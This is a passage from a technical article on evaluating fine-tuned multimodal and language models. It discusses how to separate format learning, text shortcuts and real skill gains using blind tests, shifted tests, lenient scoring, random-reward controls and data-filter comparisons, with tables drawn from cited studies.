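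Those repetitions should also use different random seeds, which set things like the order of the examples and the starting values of a LoRA add-on. Across the three seeds Shin and colleagues used, the overall gain in blind accuracy on Perception Test had a spread of only 1.1 points, but the gain on memory questions was 6.2 points with a spread of 4.2. A curve from a single run could therefore be very misleading for a small category like that.

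The training recipe should stay fixed along the curve, including the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights), the size of the LoRA add-on, the image resolution or number of video frames, and the prompt. If someone tunes the learning rate only for the largest training set, the curve will rise partly because of the tuning. Liu and colleagues tried several learning rates at every training-set size and reported the one with the best challenge score, so each of their points is slightly inflated.

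Training settings fixed in advance can be poor ones. Gupta and colleagues tried three learning rates, and the model failed to converge with two of them. If they had chosen one of those two in advance, they might have concluded that the model couldn't learn the task. It's safer to compare a few learning rates on held-out questions, at a small and a large training size, and then use one for every run.

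Choosing among checkpoints, the copies of the model saved during training, also requires held-out questions. Picking the checkpoint with the best test score favors one that scored well partly by chance, and this effect grows with the number of checkpoints. Shin and colleagues set aside part of their evaluation data for this choice and left it out of the reported scores. With videos, all questions about one room should go on the same side of the split.

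Liu and colleagues instead stopped training when accuracy on held-out *original* questions stopped improving. This required no extra challenge data and let them notice if the model forgot its old task. However, the rule favors checkpoints that have changed little, so it may understate what longer training would achieve. Whatever the stopping rule, the full-input, blind and shifted scores should all come from the same checkpoint. Otherwise the plot may show a combination of scores that no single model achieved.

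The last choice is what to put on the horizontal axis. Most studies plot the number of examples and train for a fixed number of passes over them, so the amount of training grows with the number of examples. If each update uses 32 examples, three passes over 100 examples take about 10 updates, and three passes over 10,000 take about 940. A low score at 100 examples might mean that the model needed more examples, or only that it had hardly begun to train. If the number of updates is instead fixed at 940, the model sees each of the 100 examples about 300 times and may memorise them.

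Plotting accuracy against training steps within one run takes less compute and serves a different purpose, which is to show how long to train on a given dataset. It is the natural choice for reinforcement learning, where the reward can level off long before the skill stops improving. In one of Ye and colleagues' runs, the reward passed 0.97 by step 13, while accuracy at finding points in a plot kept rising through step 75. For supervised fine-tuning, it is probably best to plot accuracy against the number of examples and also train on the smallest set for as many steps as on the largest. If the model trained on the smallest set stops improving early on held-out questions, a shortage of steps isn't what limits its score.

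### Fast gains and slow gains

The curve's shape may not be enough to separate learning the format from gaining skill. A reader might attribute a jump in the first hundred examples to the model learning the answer format, and the slow climb afterwards to skill.

Text-only mathematics provides good evidence for this. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned several language models on up to 7,500 grade-school maths problems, then had GPT-4o sort one model's wrong answers by type of mistake. Formatting mistakes levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning mistakes kept falling as the training set grew. Accuracy followed a power law, so every tenfold increase in examples multiplied it by roughly the same factor. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which a little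 supervised training on layout teaches the form and reinforcement learning then improves the reasoning.

These conditions suit the inference. Raghavendra and colleagues started from base models, which hadn't yet been trained to follow instructions and so had a lot of format to learn. The problems call for a worked solution, so there are no answer options whose wording could reveal the answer. Most importantly, the researchers examined the model's mistakes, so they didn't have to guess from the curve what it was learning.

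A text shortcut can produce either shape. The three rules for numerical reasoning are an example of a shortcut that a model may learn within 100 examples. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) found one that gives a high score with few examples and a higher score with more. The task is to tell real news articles from fake ones, and all the real articles in the dataset come from one news agency. Verma removed the agency's name, the topic labels and the duplicates, then trained a simple classifier on the words. Its F1 score (which balances missed fakes against false alarms, with 1 as perfect) was 0.933 with 543 articles and 0.981 with the full training set of about 27,000.

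Although that curve looks like a quick adjustment followed by gradual learning, the classifier was most likely learning the agency's house style throughout, first the obvious habits and then the subtle ones. On a separate set of fact-checked claims, it was barely better than chance at ranking false claims above true ones. The new items were short claims instead of articles, which may account for some of the drop.

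According to *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models* (2021), language models learn frequent shortcut features very early in training and rarer ones gradually. But a shortcut can affect a model even when few training examples contain it. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) planted actors' names in film reviews so that a name predicted whether the review was positive. The names had a marked effect when they appeared in just 0.1% of the training reviews. At 1%, the model misclassified every test review in which the name predicted the wrong label.

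On VSI-Bench, then, a model could learn within a few dozen examples that "2" is a good answer to counting questions. It would take longer to learn the usual size of a dishwasher or any other kind of object, because each kind comes up less often. A benchmark with many small regularities can produce a long, smooth climb that doesn't depend on the video. The blind curve of Shin and colleagues' video model, with its early jump and long climb, is consistent with this.

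A fast rise can also mean that the model already had the ability, not just that it learned the format. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measures how much information it takes to adapt a language model to a task by searching for the shortest program that reaches a given score using the model. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, was enough for strong performance. That is too little to contain mathematics or a foreign language, so most of the ability must already be in the model. Models also needed much less adapting after general post-training, the stage that follows pretraining, so the same benchmark can give a steeper curve for a post-trained model than for one that has only been pretrained.

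In the dining room example, such a model would at first get the number of chairs wrong, not just the format of its reply, but would start counting properly after only a hundred examples. Its counting would really improve, even though it already had the ability. Its curve could look exactly like that of a model that had only learned to reply with a letter.

The order in which a model learns to use its inputs also doesn't show which input matters more. *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) makes this point for small networks whose weights start near zero, where the input the network learns first can be the one that reduces its error less. Fine-tuning starts from a trained model, so the result may not carry over directly, but it's another reason not to rely on the curve's shape.

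### Three curves on one plot

For a multimodal model, the obvious improvement is to plot full-input, blind and shifted-test accuracy together. Suppose that a model takes a test of counting questions with four options each, so guessing gives 25%. With the video, its accuracy goes from 40% to 70% as the training set grows to 10,000 questions. The shifted test has other videos and differently written questions but also asks for a letter. These invented numbers show what the other curves might look like if the model learned only one thing:

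| Test | What the model learned | 0 examples | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full input | any of the three | 40 | 62 | 67 | 70 |
| Blind | a text shortcut | 25 | 48 | 55 | 60 |
| Blind | better counting | 25 | 25 | 26 | 26 |
| Blind | the answer format | 14 | 22 | 24 | 25 |
| Shifted, full input | a text shortcut | 36 | 37 | 36 | 35 |
| Shifted, full input | better counting | 36 | 54 | 58 | 60 |
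| Shifted, full input | the answer format | 36 | 56 | 60 | 63 |

A model that learned the shortcut is easy to spot because its blind accuracy rises by 35 points while its score on the shifted test, where the shortcut doesn't work, hardly changes. If the model learned to count instead, its blind accuracy stays near chance and its shifted score rises by 24 points.

A model that learned only the format is harder to recognise, because its shifted score also rises and its vision-blind gap widens from 26 to 45 points. The sign of format learning is its initial blind accuracy of 14%, well below chance. In this example, the untrained model could count correctly 70% of the time, but the scoring program could read only 57% of its replies. It therefore scored 40% with the video and 14% when guessing without it. If only readable replies were scored, its accuracy would be 70% both before and after fine-tuning,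 whereas the accuracy of the model that learned to count would rise from 40% to 70%. Blind accuracy can be below chance for other reasons, such as filtering, so someone still has to look at the replies.

Real models usually learn some mixture of the three, and then even these curves can mislead. In Shin and colleagues' experiment, for example, only the blind score revealed the shortcut on the shifted test. So it's worth running the shifted test blind as well, which requires no extra training.

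Inoculation also plots the model's score on something it could do before fine-tuning. If that score falls, fine-tuning may have taught the model habits that suit the benchmark but lower its performance on other tasks.

### Training on the test questions themselves

In the extreme case, a model has trained on the test questions. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Reasoning Multimodal Large Language Model*, simulated this by fine-tuning two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on the test questions and answers of RealWorldQA, a benchmark of questions about images, and then testing them on the same questions. Brown and colleagues' audit avoids testing models on questions they trained on.

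They also changed the task while keeping the images. The models had to write a caption, propose a question about the image, and judge whether a given answer to a question was correct. Another model graded the captions and proposed questions. A model that understands the images better should improve at some of this, while one that has memorised the answers shouldn't. These are the scores that they discuss:

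| Model | Task | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | answering the test questions | 58.82 | 96.21 |
| 3B | captioning | 88.50 | 85.16 |
| 3B | proposing questions | 70.78 | 63.40 |
| 7B | answering the test questions | 63.27 | 96.21 |
| 7B | captioning | 91.58 | 90.75 |
| 7B | judging answers | 89.43 | 89.18 |

Both models gained more than 30 points at answering but did not improve on the other tasks shown. They also ended with exactly the same score despite their different sizes, as one might expect if both had memorised nearly everything.

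The losses on the other tasks are less convincing. The 3B model's score for proposing questions fell by about 7 points, but another table in the paper lists the same model before fine-tuning at 91.71% on the same task and benchmark, over 20 points above the starting score here. When two evaluations of the same model differ that much, a 7-point drop is weak evidence of a real loss. Captioning scores of around 90% also left little room for improvement.

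Liu and Zhang propose treating uneven scores across tasks as a warning sign of contamination. This works for the 3B model, whose scores became slightly more spread out, but not for the 7B model. The 7B model's standard deviation across the four tasks fell from 13.31 to 10.28 points because the leaked answers raised its score on answering, which had been its weakest task. Comparing each task before and after fine-tuning avoids this problem, but it requires a copy of the model from before the contamination, which outsiders rarely have.

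Even with that copy, a flat captioning score wouldn't prove that a model had seen the test. Ordinary fine-tuning on short answers might also leave that score flat, and the experiment has no comparison model trained on similar questions from outside the test set.

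## Measuring how much of the gain is answer format

Blind and shifted tests can't reliably distinguish a model that has learned only the answer format from one that has learned to count. Another method, comparing the number of malformed answers before and after fine-tuning, measures only part of what a model can learn about format.

In the dining room example, the model has to give an answer that the scoring program can read, such as "B". It also has to handle the question type, which means comparing the visual input with the listed options and giving the letter of the best match. Small language models often answer "A" whatever the options are. A model can also learn patterns in a benchmark's options, for instance that the largest number is rarely right.

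Counting malformed answers shows only how often a model's answers can't be read. A model that replies "A" to every question produces no malformed answers, and neither does one that has learned to avoid the largest number.

| What the model learns | Malformed answers | A test that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| to give a readable answer | fewer | scoring the same replies with a more lenient program |
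| to handle the question type | may not change | asking the same thing without listing options |
| how authors tend to write options | no change | blind accuracy |

The question type can greatly affect whether a model appears to know a fact. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked when a language model became able to retrieve facts in different kinds of task during pretraining. The model became competent at completing sentences after 70,000 training steps, at multiple choice after 99,000, and at a negated form of multiple choice only after 868,000. A multiple-choice test at 80,000 steps would have missed facts that the model could already produce when completing sentences.

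### Scoring the same replies twice

Whether an answer counts as malformed depends on the program that reads it. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured how much this matters for text-only models trained on mathematics with RLVR. Lyu gave multiple-choice questions from other subjects to these models and to the base models they came from, then scored the stored replies with several public programs and with a new one. Some of the public programs read only an answer inside a LaTeX command that draws a box around it. Lyu's program also accepts an answer stated in the text. The difference between the two gains is the format gain:

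*format gain = gain according to the public program − gain according to the lenient program*

Five programs scored the same replies from Qwen2.5-7B to 500 science questions and produced different gains. The prompt had asked for the answer in a box, and the two programs that read only the box showed a gain of 30.6 points. Lyu's program showed 9.8, and a public program that also searches the text for answer letters showed 1.0. Another public program, which looks for a line beginning "Answer:", showed a loss of 1.8. Even the 9.8 is probably too high, because Lyu's program missed some base-model answers that the first public program could read.

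Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three benchmarks, the average gain was 22.5 points with the public programs and 4.0 points with Lyu's program. So 82% of the gain came from where the models wrote their answers. When other language models read a sample of the replies instead, that share was 77%.

These percentages don't hold for every model or prompt. In a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with a different recipe, the format share was only 2%, with a 95% interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. The base model in that pair already boxed its answers when asked. The share also fell to 31% for one of the smaller pairs on one benchmark when Lyu used a different prompt.

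Anyone who has saved the replies from a multimodal experiment can run the same check without new training. But the check won't detect when a model has stopped answering "A" to everything, because both programs parse "A" the same way.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues proposed an adjustment that covers more than readability: train every model on the same task before comparing them. They tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. To compare models trained before and after November 2023, they fitted this equation:

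*A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r*

Here A is accuracy, C is the computation used in pretraining, c is the point at which models start to beat guessing, and r is the chance level. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computation. The lead was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned all the models for three passes over the same data. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 maths problems. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, whose remaining lead was small and not statistically significant. The researchers could also create a similar lead among the older models by fine-tuning only some of them, and remove it by fine-tuning them all.

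Their most useful experiment for isolating the effect of question type needed no training. In a *cloze* test, the prompt lists no options, and the model's answer is the option text to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation. On ARC and HellaSwag, two other benchmarks, newer models had no significant lead over older ones in the cloze version but had a large lead when the same questions listed lettered options. On MMLU, the lead disappeared when the researchers switched to cloze. Much of the newer models' apparent advantage in knowledge was therefore skill at multiple choice. Counting malformed answers would not have revealed this, because standard MMLU scoring takes whichever letter the model gives the highest probability, so every answer is readable.

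The maths result is harder to interpret because training on 600,000 maths problems probably teaches some maths as well as the format. Two models that score the same afterwards have similar potential on the task, but this doesn't show that they differed only in format before. The adjustment is therefore better suited to comparing models than to measuring how much of one model's gain is format.

It could still give a better baseline for a multimodal experiment. Training on the MMLU-style questions also removed the lead on ARC and HellaSwag, so the preparation doesn't have to resemble the test closely. Before fine-tuning a model on VSI-Bench, someone could train a copy of it on multiple-choice questions about unrelated videos. If the VSI-Bench model beats this copy, the difference is unlikely to come from more readable answers or familiarity with multiple choice, though it could still come from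 a text shortcut.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the approach to 61 models and 24 benchmarks and found that it makes model rankings agree better across benchmarks. They still consider ordinary testing useful for judging how a model performs as it is, since people will use the model without the extra training.

The preparation needs training data, and the choice of data affects the result. When Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one small model on 1,000 examples from different sources, its score on a maths benchmark varied by more than 16 points. Their reinforcement learning method avoids this because it needs only one labelled example and rewards a model's majority answers to the benchmark's own questions. With this method, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters went from 0.6% to 40.5% on the same benchmark, while a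 version already fine-tuned for reasoning went from 50.0% to 46.3%, reducing the gap between them from 49 points to less than 6.

To check that this training hadn't inflated the scores, Wang and Heckel trained several models on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. The scores on the two halves were nearly the same, so the models hadn't merely fitted the questions they trained on, though they may still have learned more than the format.

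Training can fail without the single labelled example. On a clinical diagnosis benchmark, a small model trained without it learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its replies. The model earned rewards for these replies because they matched the majority vote. Counting malformed answers would not have revealed the problem.

The preparation changes little if a model already knows the format, as with the newer models in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' study. Whether a model knows the format matters when a low score is supposed to show that it lacks knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) pretrained language models on data filtered to remove text about potentially dangerous biology, then tested them with four-option questions on the subject. A low score could mean that the filter worked or that the model was bad at multiple choice. The second explanation seems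 unlikely, because a model with the same design and amount of training but unfiltered data scored 50%, twice chance, and filtering didn't noticeably harm unrelated abilities. Extra multiple-choice training tests this more directly, since it should raise the filtered models' scores if the format was holding them back.

### The error count in AVRT

Araujo, Bhati and colleagues (2026) addressed the question of format directly in *AVRT*. They wanted to teach a model to reason about sound and vision together, but had few worked examples to train it on. So they had one model reason about the video frames, another reason about the audio, and a text-only language model merge the two explanations. They kept only questions that both the video and audio models had answered correctly, and this filter itself raised the final score. They then trained Qwen2.5-Omni-3B on about 18,000 of the merged explanations,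 followed by reinforcement learning on about 40,000 questions.

The main test was OmniBench, which has 1,142 questions, each with an image and an audio clip. The training questions came from AVQA, which uses short videos, so the test involved a distribution shift. Accuracy rose from 50.2% to 56.3%.

Araujo and colleagues divided the errors into two kinds. Malformed answers fell from 0.9% to 0.2%, and wrong but well-formed answers fell from 48.9% to 43.0%. They concluded that the gain came "predominantly from enhanced cross-modal reasoning rather than format learning". The error rates after fine-tuning imply an accuracy of 56.8%, not the reported 56.3%, but half a point makes little difference to the argument.

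The count rules out readable answers as the main explanation for the gain, because making every malformed reply readable would have added at most 0.9 points, even if the base model had been right in all of them. But the well-formed wrong answers cover every other kind of failure. The model may have misheard the clip, favoured one letter, lacked a text shortcut that it later learned, or failed to combine the sound with the image. A drop in these errors shows that the model improved, but not which kind of failure became less common.

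The single-input results are more informative. The researchers replaced the audio with silence or the image with a blank, and also tested a model that had only the reinforcement learning:

| Model | Audio only (%) | Image only (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 39.4 | 42.7 | 50.2 |
| reinforcement learning only | 41.1 | 43.2 | 52.3 |
| AVRT | 41.9 | 45.8 | 56.3 |

AVRT gained 2.5 points with audio alone, 3.1 with the image alone and 6.1 with both. Adding the audio to the image raised the score by 7.5 points before training and 10.5 afterwards, as one would expect if the model had got better at combining them.

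However, separate improvements in listening and looking could produce almost the same numbers. If better listening fixed 2.5% of the questions and better looking fixed a different 3.1%, the gain with both inputs would be 5.6 points even if the model was no better at combining them. This is more plausible because the model also improved on audio-only benchmarks, by 8.9 points on MMAU and 3.6 on MMAR.

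A text shortcut could also have contributed to all three OmniBench gains, and Araujo and colleagues report no test with both the audio and the image removed. The change of dataset makes a shortcut less likely but doesn't rule it out. The single-input gains are also small for a test of this size. If training changed 30% of the answers from wrong to right or from right to wrong, each gain would have a 95% margin of error of about 3 points from the choice of questions alone.

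Araujo and colleagues also ran controls that gave the student the right answers without useful reasoning. One trained it on answer letters alone. Another trained it on replies with the right layout and answer but generic filler in place of the reasoning.

| Training | OmniBench (%) | DailyOmni (%) | MMAR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 50.2 | 43.1 | 53.7 |
| answer letters | 46.0 | 47.1 | 38.0 |
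| answer letters, then reinforcement learning | 12.5 | 28.9 | 45.2 |
| filler reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 21.3 | 29.9 | 22.1 |
| AVRT | 56.3 | 49.2 | 57.3 |

None of the controls matched AVRT, which Araujo and colleagues take as evidence that the content of the reasoning drives the gain. But two of the controls had lost abilities that the base model had, so they can't be used to measure how much of AVRT's gain came from format. The model trained with answer letters and reinforcement learning gave invalid replies to 48% of OmniBench questions. Its valid replies, like those of the filler model, were right only about a quarter of the time, which is what guessing among four options would give. The model trained only on letters didn't have this problem, and on DailyOmni, a benchmark of everyday videos, it gained 4.0 points, about two thirds of AVRT's 6.1.

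A fairer comparison trains the student on real reasoning from only one teacher. The student trained on the audio teacher's explanations reached 51.0% on OmniBench, and the one trained on the video teacher's reached 52.1%, against 56.3% for the one trained on merged explanations. This is probably the best evidence that merging audio and video explanations helped, because all three students learned from worked explanations.

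But the style of the explanations seems to matter too. When a Gemma model rather than a Qwen model merged the teachers' explanations, the student scored only 48.5%, below its starting point. Araujo and colleagues attribute this to the Qwen model's closer match with the student, which is also a Qwen model. Without the reward for writing explanations of a suitable length, the gain on DailyOmni was also smaller, at 2.4 points instead of 6.1.

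The AVRT experiments are good evidence that the model learned more than how to produce a readable answer. They are weaker evidence that it got better at combining sound and image, and they don't show how much of the 6.1 points came from that improvement.

### Bringing out an ability the model already had

A gain can also survive every correction for format without the model having learned a new skill. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, showed this with text-only mathematics by replacing the reward in RLVR with ones that contain little or no information about the right answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and improved with every reward they tried:

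| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| the correct answer | 29.1 |
| the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| a particular incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| a coin toss | 21.4 |
| any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewarding a model by coin toss can't teach it mathematics. Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain from this training to the model's existing habit of writing Python code as part of its reasoning, though it couldn't run the code. Before training, 65% of its replies contained code, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of the others. After training with the coin-toss rewards, over 90% of its replies contained code.

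Making the model begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training. The same opening lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which didn't have the habit of using Python, from 36.8% to 15.2%.

The gain from rewarding boxed answers had a similar source, even though that reward appears to test only format. The gain disappeared when the researchers rewarded boxed answers only if the reply contained no Python. If the model had gained mainly by putting its answers where the scoring program could find them, it should still have improved. A reward for format can therefore change how a model solves problems, so the resulting gain is a poor measure of format learning.

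It is less clear why rewarding answers by coin toss has any consistent effect, since good answers are rewarded and penalised equally often. The training method limits how far a single update can change the model's probabilities, and Shao and colleagues argue that this limit, called clipping, favours what the model already tends to do. Without clipping, random rewards sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

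Others doubt that clipping is the main reason. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews two rival explanations. One is that the model had seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. The other is that strong models can benefit from random rewards in general. Chen et al. (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, also argue that such rewards can help without contamination.

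*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that using the official chat template, which marks where the user's message and the model's reply begin, greatly lowers the Qwen base models' scores before training. Part of the gain after training may therefore come from the models getting used to this format.

The results depended heavily on the model family. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, random rewards did little for the Llama and OLMo models or made them worse, and OLMo improved significantly only when it was rewarded for correct answers. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the rewards unrelated to correctness had much less effect on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's training data ended. They changed its score there by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

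The model's family may not be the whole explanation, because what the prompt brings out in a particular model also seems to matter. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens (pieces of text). The results differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a maths problem, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

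This matters for multimodal research because many of its experiments, including those of Shin and colleagues and the AVRT study, use Qwen models. Training could make such a model use an existing way of reasoning more often, which would raise its accuracy even on questions it already answered in a readable form. Researchers can check for this by repeating the reinforcement learning with random rewards on the same questions and images, using both the original model and one from another family. If the score rises about as much as it did with correct rewards, the model didn't need to be told which answers were right in order to improve. Even if random rewards have no effect, correct rewards may still have brought out an existing ability, because they can reinforce it much more reliably than random ones.

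## How the choice of data filter changes the learning curve

A fine-tuning curve depends on which examples a model trains on as well as how many. Researchers often have more training questions than they want to use, so they use a filter, a rule or program that decides which ones to keep. The choice of filter affects how far accuracy rises and what the rise is likely to mean.

The simplest choice is a random subset. If "2" is the answer to half of the counting questions in a pool of 10,000, it will be the answer to about half of those in a random 1,000. Format familiarity, text shortcuts and better understanding are therefore about as likely to explain a gain from training on the random subset as a gain from training on the full pool. Other filters change how likely each explanation is, and the random subset's score is needed to tell by how much.

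### Difficulty for a given model

A difficulty filter drops questions that a model can already answer. Most of the top entries in DCVLR (Data Curation for Vision-Language Reasoning) used one. The organisers of this 2025 competition fixed the model, the training recipe and the scoring, and entrants could change only the data. In *Data-Efficient Curation for Multimodal Reasoning under Fixed Training Protocols*, Shin, Buriek and colleagues (2026) analysed their own entry. (They are a different team from the Shin and colleagues who fine-tuned the video model.) To measure difficulty, they had the base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answer each question 16 times and counted the correct answers.

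The team's entry of 1,000 examples raised the aggregate score from 38.4% to 46.0%. The aggregate weights ten benchmarks by their number of questions, and nearly half of the questions come from LiveXivTQA, a benchmark about the contents of scientific papers. Accuracy on LiveXivTQA rose from 56.8% to 74.5%, which added 8.4 points to the aggregate, while the other nine benchmarks together lowered it by 0.8. The team had chosen its examples from a collection called Walton, partly because Walton resembled LiveXivTQA.

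After the competition, they compared several ways of choosing 1,000 examples from Walton:

| Training examples | Correct answers by the base model, out of 16 | Aggregate score (%) | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | | 38.4 | |
| random | any | 47.5 | 1.0 |
| easy | 15 or more | 44.0 | 2.4 |
| moderate | 8 or fewer | 49.1 | 0.2 |
| hard | 3 or fewer | 47.2 | 2.3 |

The random subset beat the team's own competition entry. The model trained with the moderate filter gained 10.7 points over the base model, but 9.1 of these came from training on Walton at all and only 1.6 from the filter. Difficulty was still the strongest signal the team tested, and balancing the topics or mixing in synthetic examples did no better.

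Most of the 1.6 points came from OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems. The base model scored 13.4% on it, the model trained on randomly chosen data scored 11.2%, and the model trained on filtered data scored 14.4%. So the filter helped on this benchmark mainly by avoiding the loss caused by training on random data.

More data hardly changed the average. With random examples, the aggregate was 47.0% at 250 examples, 47.5% at 1,000, 47.2% at 5,000 and 46.7% at 10,000. The spread between runs fell from 2.0 points at 250 examples to 0.3 at 7,500. The spread at 250 examples is larger than the filter's advantage at 1,000, so comparing one run per filter at 250 could easily rank the filters in the wrong order.

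A difficulty filter removes questions the model already answers reliably, including those it can guess from the text. But it doesn't remove patterns the model has yet to learn, and it can create new ones. If a model habitually answers "A", it correctly answers many questions whose answer is A, and the filter drops them. The remaining answers lean towards B, C and D, so the model can learn to avoid A.

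The scoring program also affects which examples the filter selects. A strict program may reject a correct answer because of its form, and the filter would then treat the question as "difficult" and collect an example that teaches the format. Shin, Buriek and colleagues reduced this risk by having a language model judge unclear replies. But they do not report blind accuracy, so the gain on LiveXivTQA could still come partly from text shortcuts.

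Difficulty also depends on the model used to measure it. Using examples that were difficult for Qwen2.5-VL instead of random ones raised Molmo-7B's score from 18.2% to 23.3% and Phi-4's from 31.4% to 32.7%, but lowered Gemma3-4B's from 31.6% to 30.7%. These were quick checks with few repetitions, so the smaller differences may be noise.

*MMFineReason* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter filter, keeping only the 123,000 of 1.8 million examples that a model with 4 billion parameters failed in all four attempts. Training on these examples, about 7% of the data, gave an average score of 73.3, compared with 75.7 for the full set. This doesn't show that choosing difficult examples kept the score close, because 123,000 random examples might have done as well. Another result in the paper makes this plausible. Training on a single source with about 39,000 examples gave 72.8% on reasoning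 benchmarks, and training on one with about 1.5 million gave 73.6%.

### Difficulty and quality as rated by another model

Difficulty can also mean how hard a question looks to a judge. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OMNITHOUGHTVIS*, had one model write a worked solution to each question and another rate the question's difficulty and the solution's quality from 1 to 5. They then trained on about 100,000 examples chosen in four ways:

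| Filter | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| random | 30.93 |
| quality 5 | 29.48 |
| difficulty 4 or 5 | 31.56 |
| quality 5 and difficulty 4 or 5 | 31.39 |

Filtering by difficulty alone gave the highest score, but its lead over the combined filter is 0.17 points, or fewer than two questions in a thousand. The paper doesn't name the benchmark used for these scores or report how much they vary between runs.

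The noise may well be larger than that lead. The judge gave the top quality rating to 91.5% of the solutions in the finished dataset, so the quality filter removes little, and its subset should closely resemble a random one. Yet the model trained on the filtered subset scored 1.45 points lower than the one trained on a random subset. Either the few examples the filter removed were unusually useful, perhaps because they included the hardest questions, or differences of this size can arise by chance.

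A quality filter gives the model clean examples of how to format an answer, so if anything it makes format familiarity a more likely explanation for a gain. It doesn't remove text shortcuts, because a question with a well-written solution can still be answerable without its image.

### Agreement between single-modality teachers

AVRT's filter keeps only the questions that the video and audio teachers both answer correctly, which was about 20,000 of the 40,000 training questions. The student model scored 56.3% on OmniBench when trained on explanations for the filtered questions, compared with 53.6% when trained on explanations for all 40,000.

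Araujo and colleagues attribute the difference to better explanations. This is plausible, because explanations that end in wrong answers are poor examples to imitate. But the filter changed the number of examples, the mix of questions and the share of faulty explanations together, and the comparison doesn't include a random subset of 20,000 examples to control for size. If training on the larger set also took one pass with the same batch size, it involved about twice as many updates.

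The filter keeps only questions that one model answered correctly from the video without the sound and another answered correctly from the sound without the video, which is an odd choice for teaching a model to combine the two. Some of these answers were lucky guesses, but the video model alone scored 81.4% on held-out questions from the same dataset. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' statement that 99% of the selected questions require both inputs. Both models also read the question and its options, so a question whose wording gives the answer away passes easily. The filter therefore makes it more likely that a gain comes from text shortcuts or better single-input skills rather than from a better ability to combine sound and vision.

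To check whether the student had improved only on easy questions, Araujo and colleagues sorted the OmniBench questions by how many of the same two teachers answered them correctly. Accuracy rose by 6.4 points on the 64 questions that both teachers answered correctly, by 5.7 on the 456 that only one did, and by 6.5 on the 619 that neither did. So the benefit isn't limited to the kind of question the filter keeps. But the gains are nearly equal, and if training had mainly taught the student to combine its inputs, one might expect the largest gain on the questions that neither teacher could answer from one input.

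### Removing predictable examples

AFLite, the older filter on which Brown and colleagues modelled Iterative Bias Pruning, aims directly at shortcuts. It first appeared in *WinoGrande* (2019), a set of commonsense problems, and Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, studied it on larger datasets. On SNLI, the language inference dataset, it works like this:

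1. Fine-tune a language model, RoBERTa, on a tenth of the examples and set those aside. Use this model to turn each remaining example into a list of numbers.
2. Train a simple linear classifier on 50,000 randomly chosen examples and have it predict the labels of the others. Do this for 64 random splits.
3. Give each example a predictability score, which is the share of these predictions that were right.
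4. Remove the 10,000 examples with the highest scores, as long as the scores are at least 0.75.
5. Repeat from step 2 until fewer than 10,000 examples reach 0.75, or until the dataset has shrunk to a chosen size.

After this filtering, a gain is less likely to come from a shortcut that a linear classifier can detect. But the classifier's input is the whole example, so the filter can also remove examples that are predictable just because they are easy. For instance, AFLite removed a pair with no obvious flaw, in which a man in a green apron smiles behind a food stand and the hypothesis is "A man smiles."

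Some shortcuts may also survive filtering. A RoBERTa model that read only the hypotheses scored 72.0% on the original SNLI and 48.5% on the filtered version. Guessing among three labels would give 33%, but always answering "neutral" might do better on the filtered version because it contains many more "neutral" examples.

Le Bras and colleagues also compared training sets on tests that AFLite had not altered. One was HANS, which contains sentence pairs whose hypothesis reuses words from the premise without following from it. They trained RoBERTa five times on each set and measured accuracy on three kinds of word reuse:

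| Training data | Same words (%) | Unbroken stretch of the premise (%) | Complete phrase of the premise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 550,000 examples | 88.4 | 28.2 | 21.7 |
| 182,000 random examples | 56.6 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| 182,000 AFLite examples | 94.1 | 46.3 | 38.5 |

The filtered set beat the random one by 25 to 38 points, and it also beat the full set, which is three times as large. Few filter comparisons have such good controls, but the researchers used only the HANS pairs for which "entailment" is wrong. A model trained on extra neutral examples may answer "entailment" less often and score higher without understanding the sentences better. On another test, the random subset scored 56.4% on questions about world knowledge, against 53.9% for the filtered one.

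### When the filter also shapes the test set

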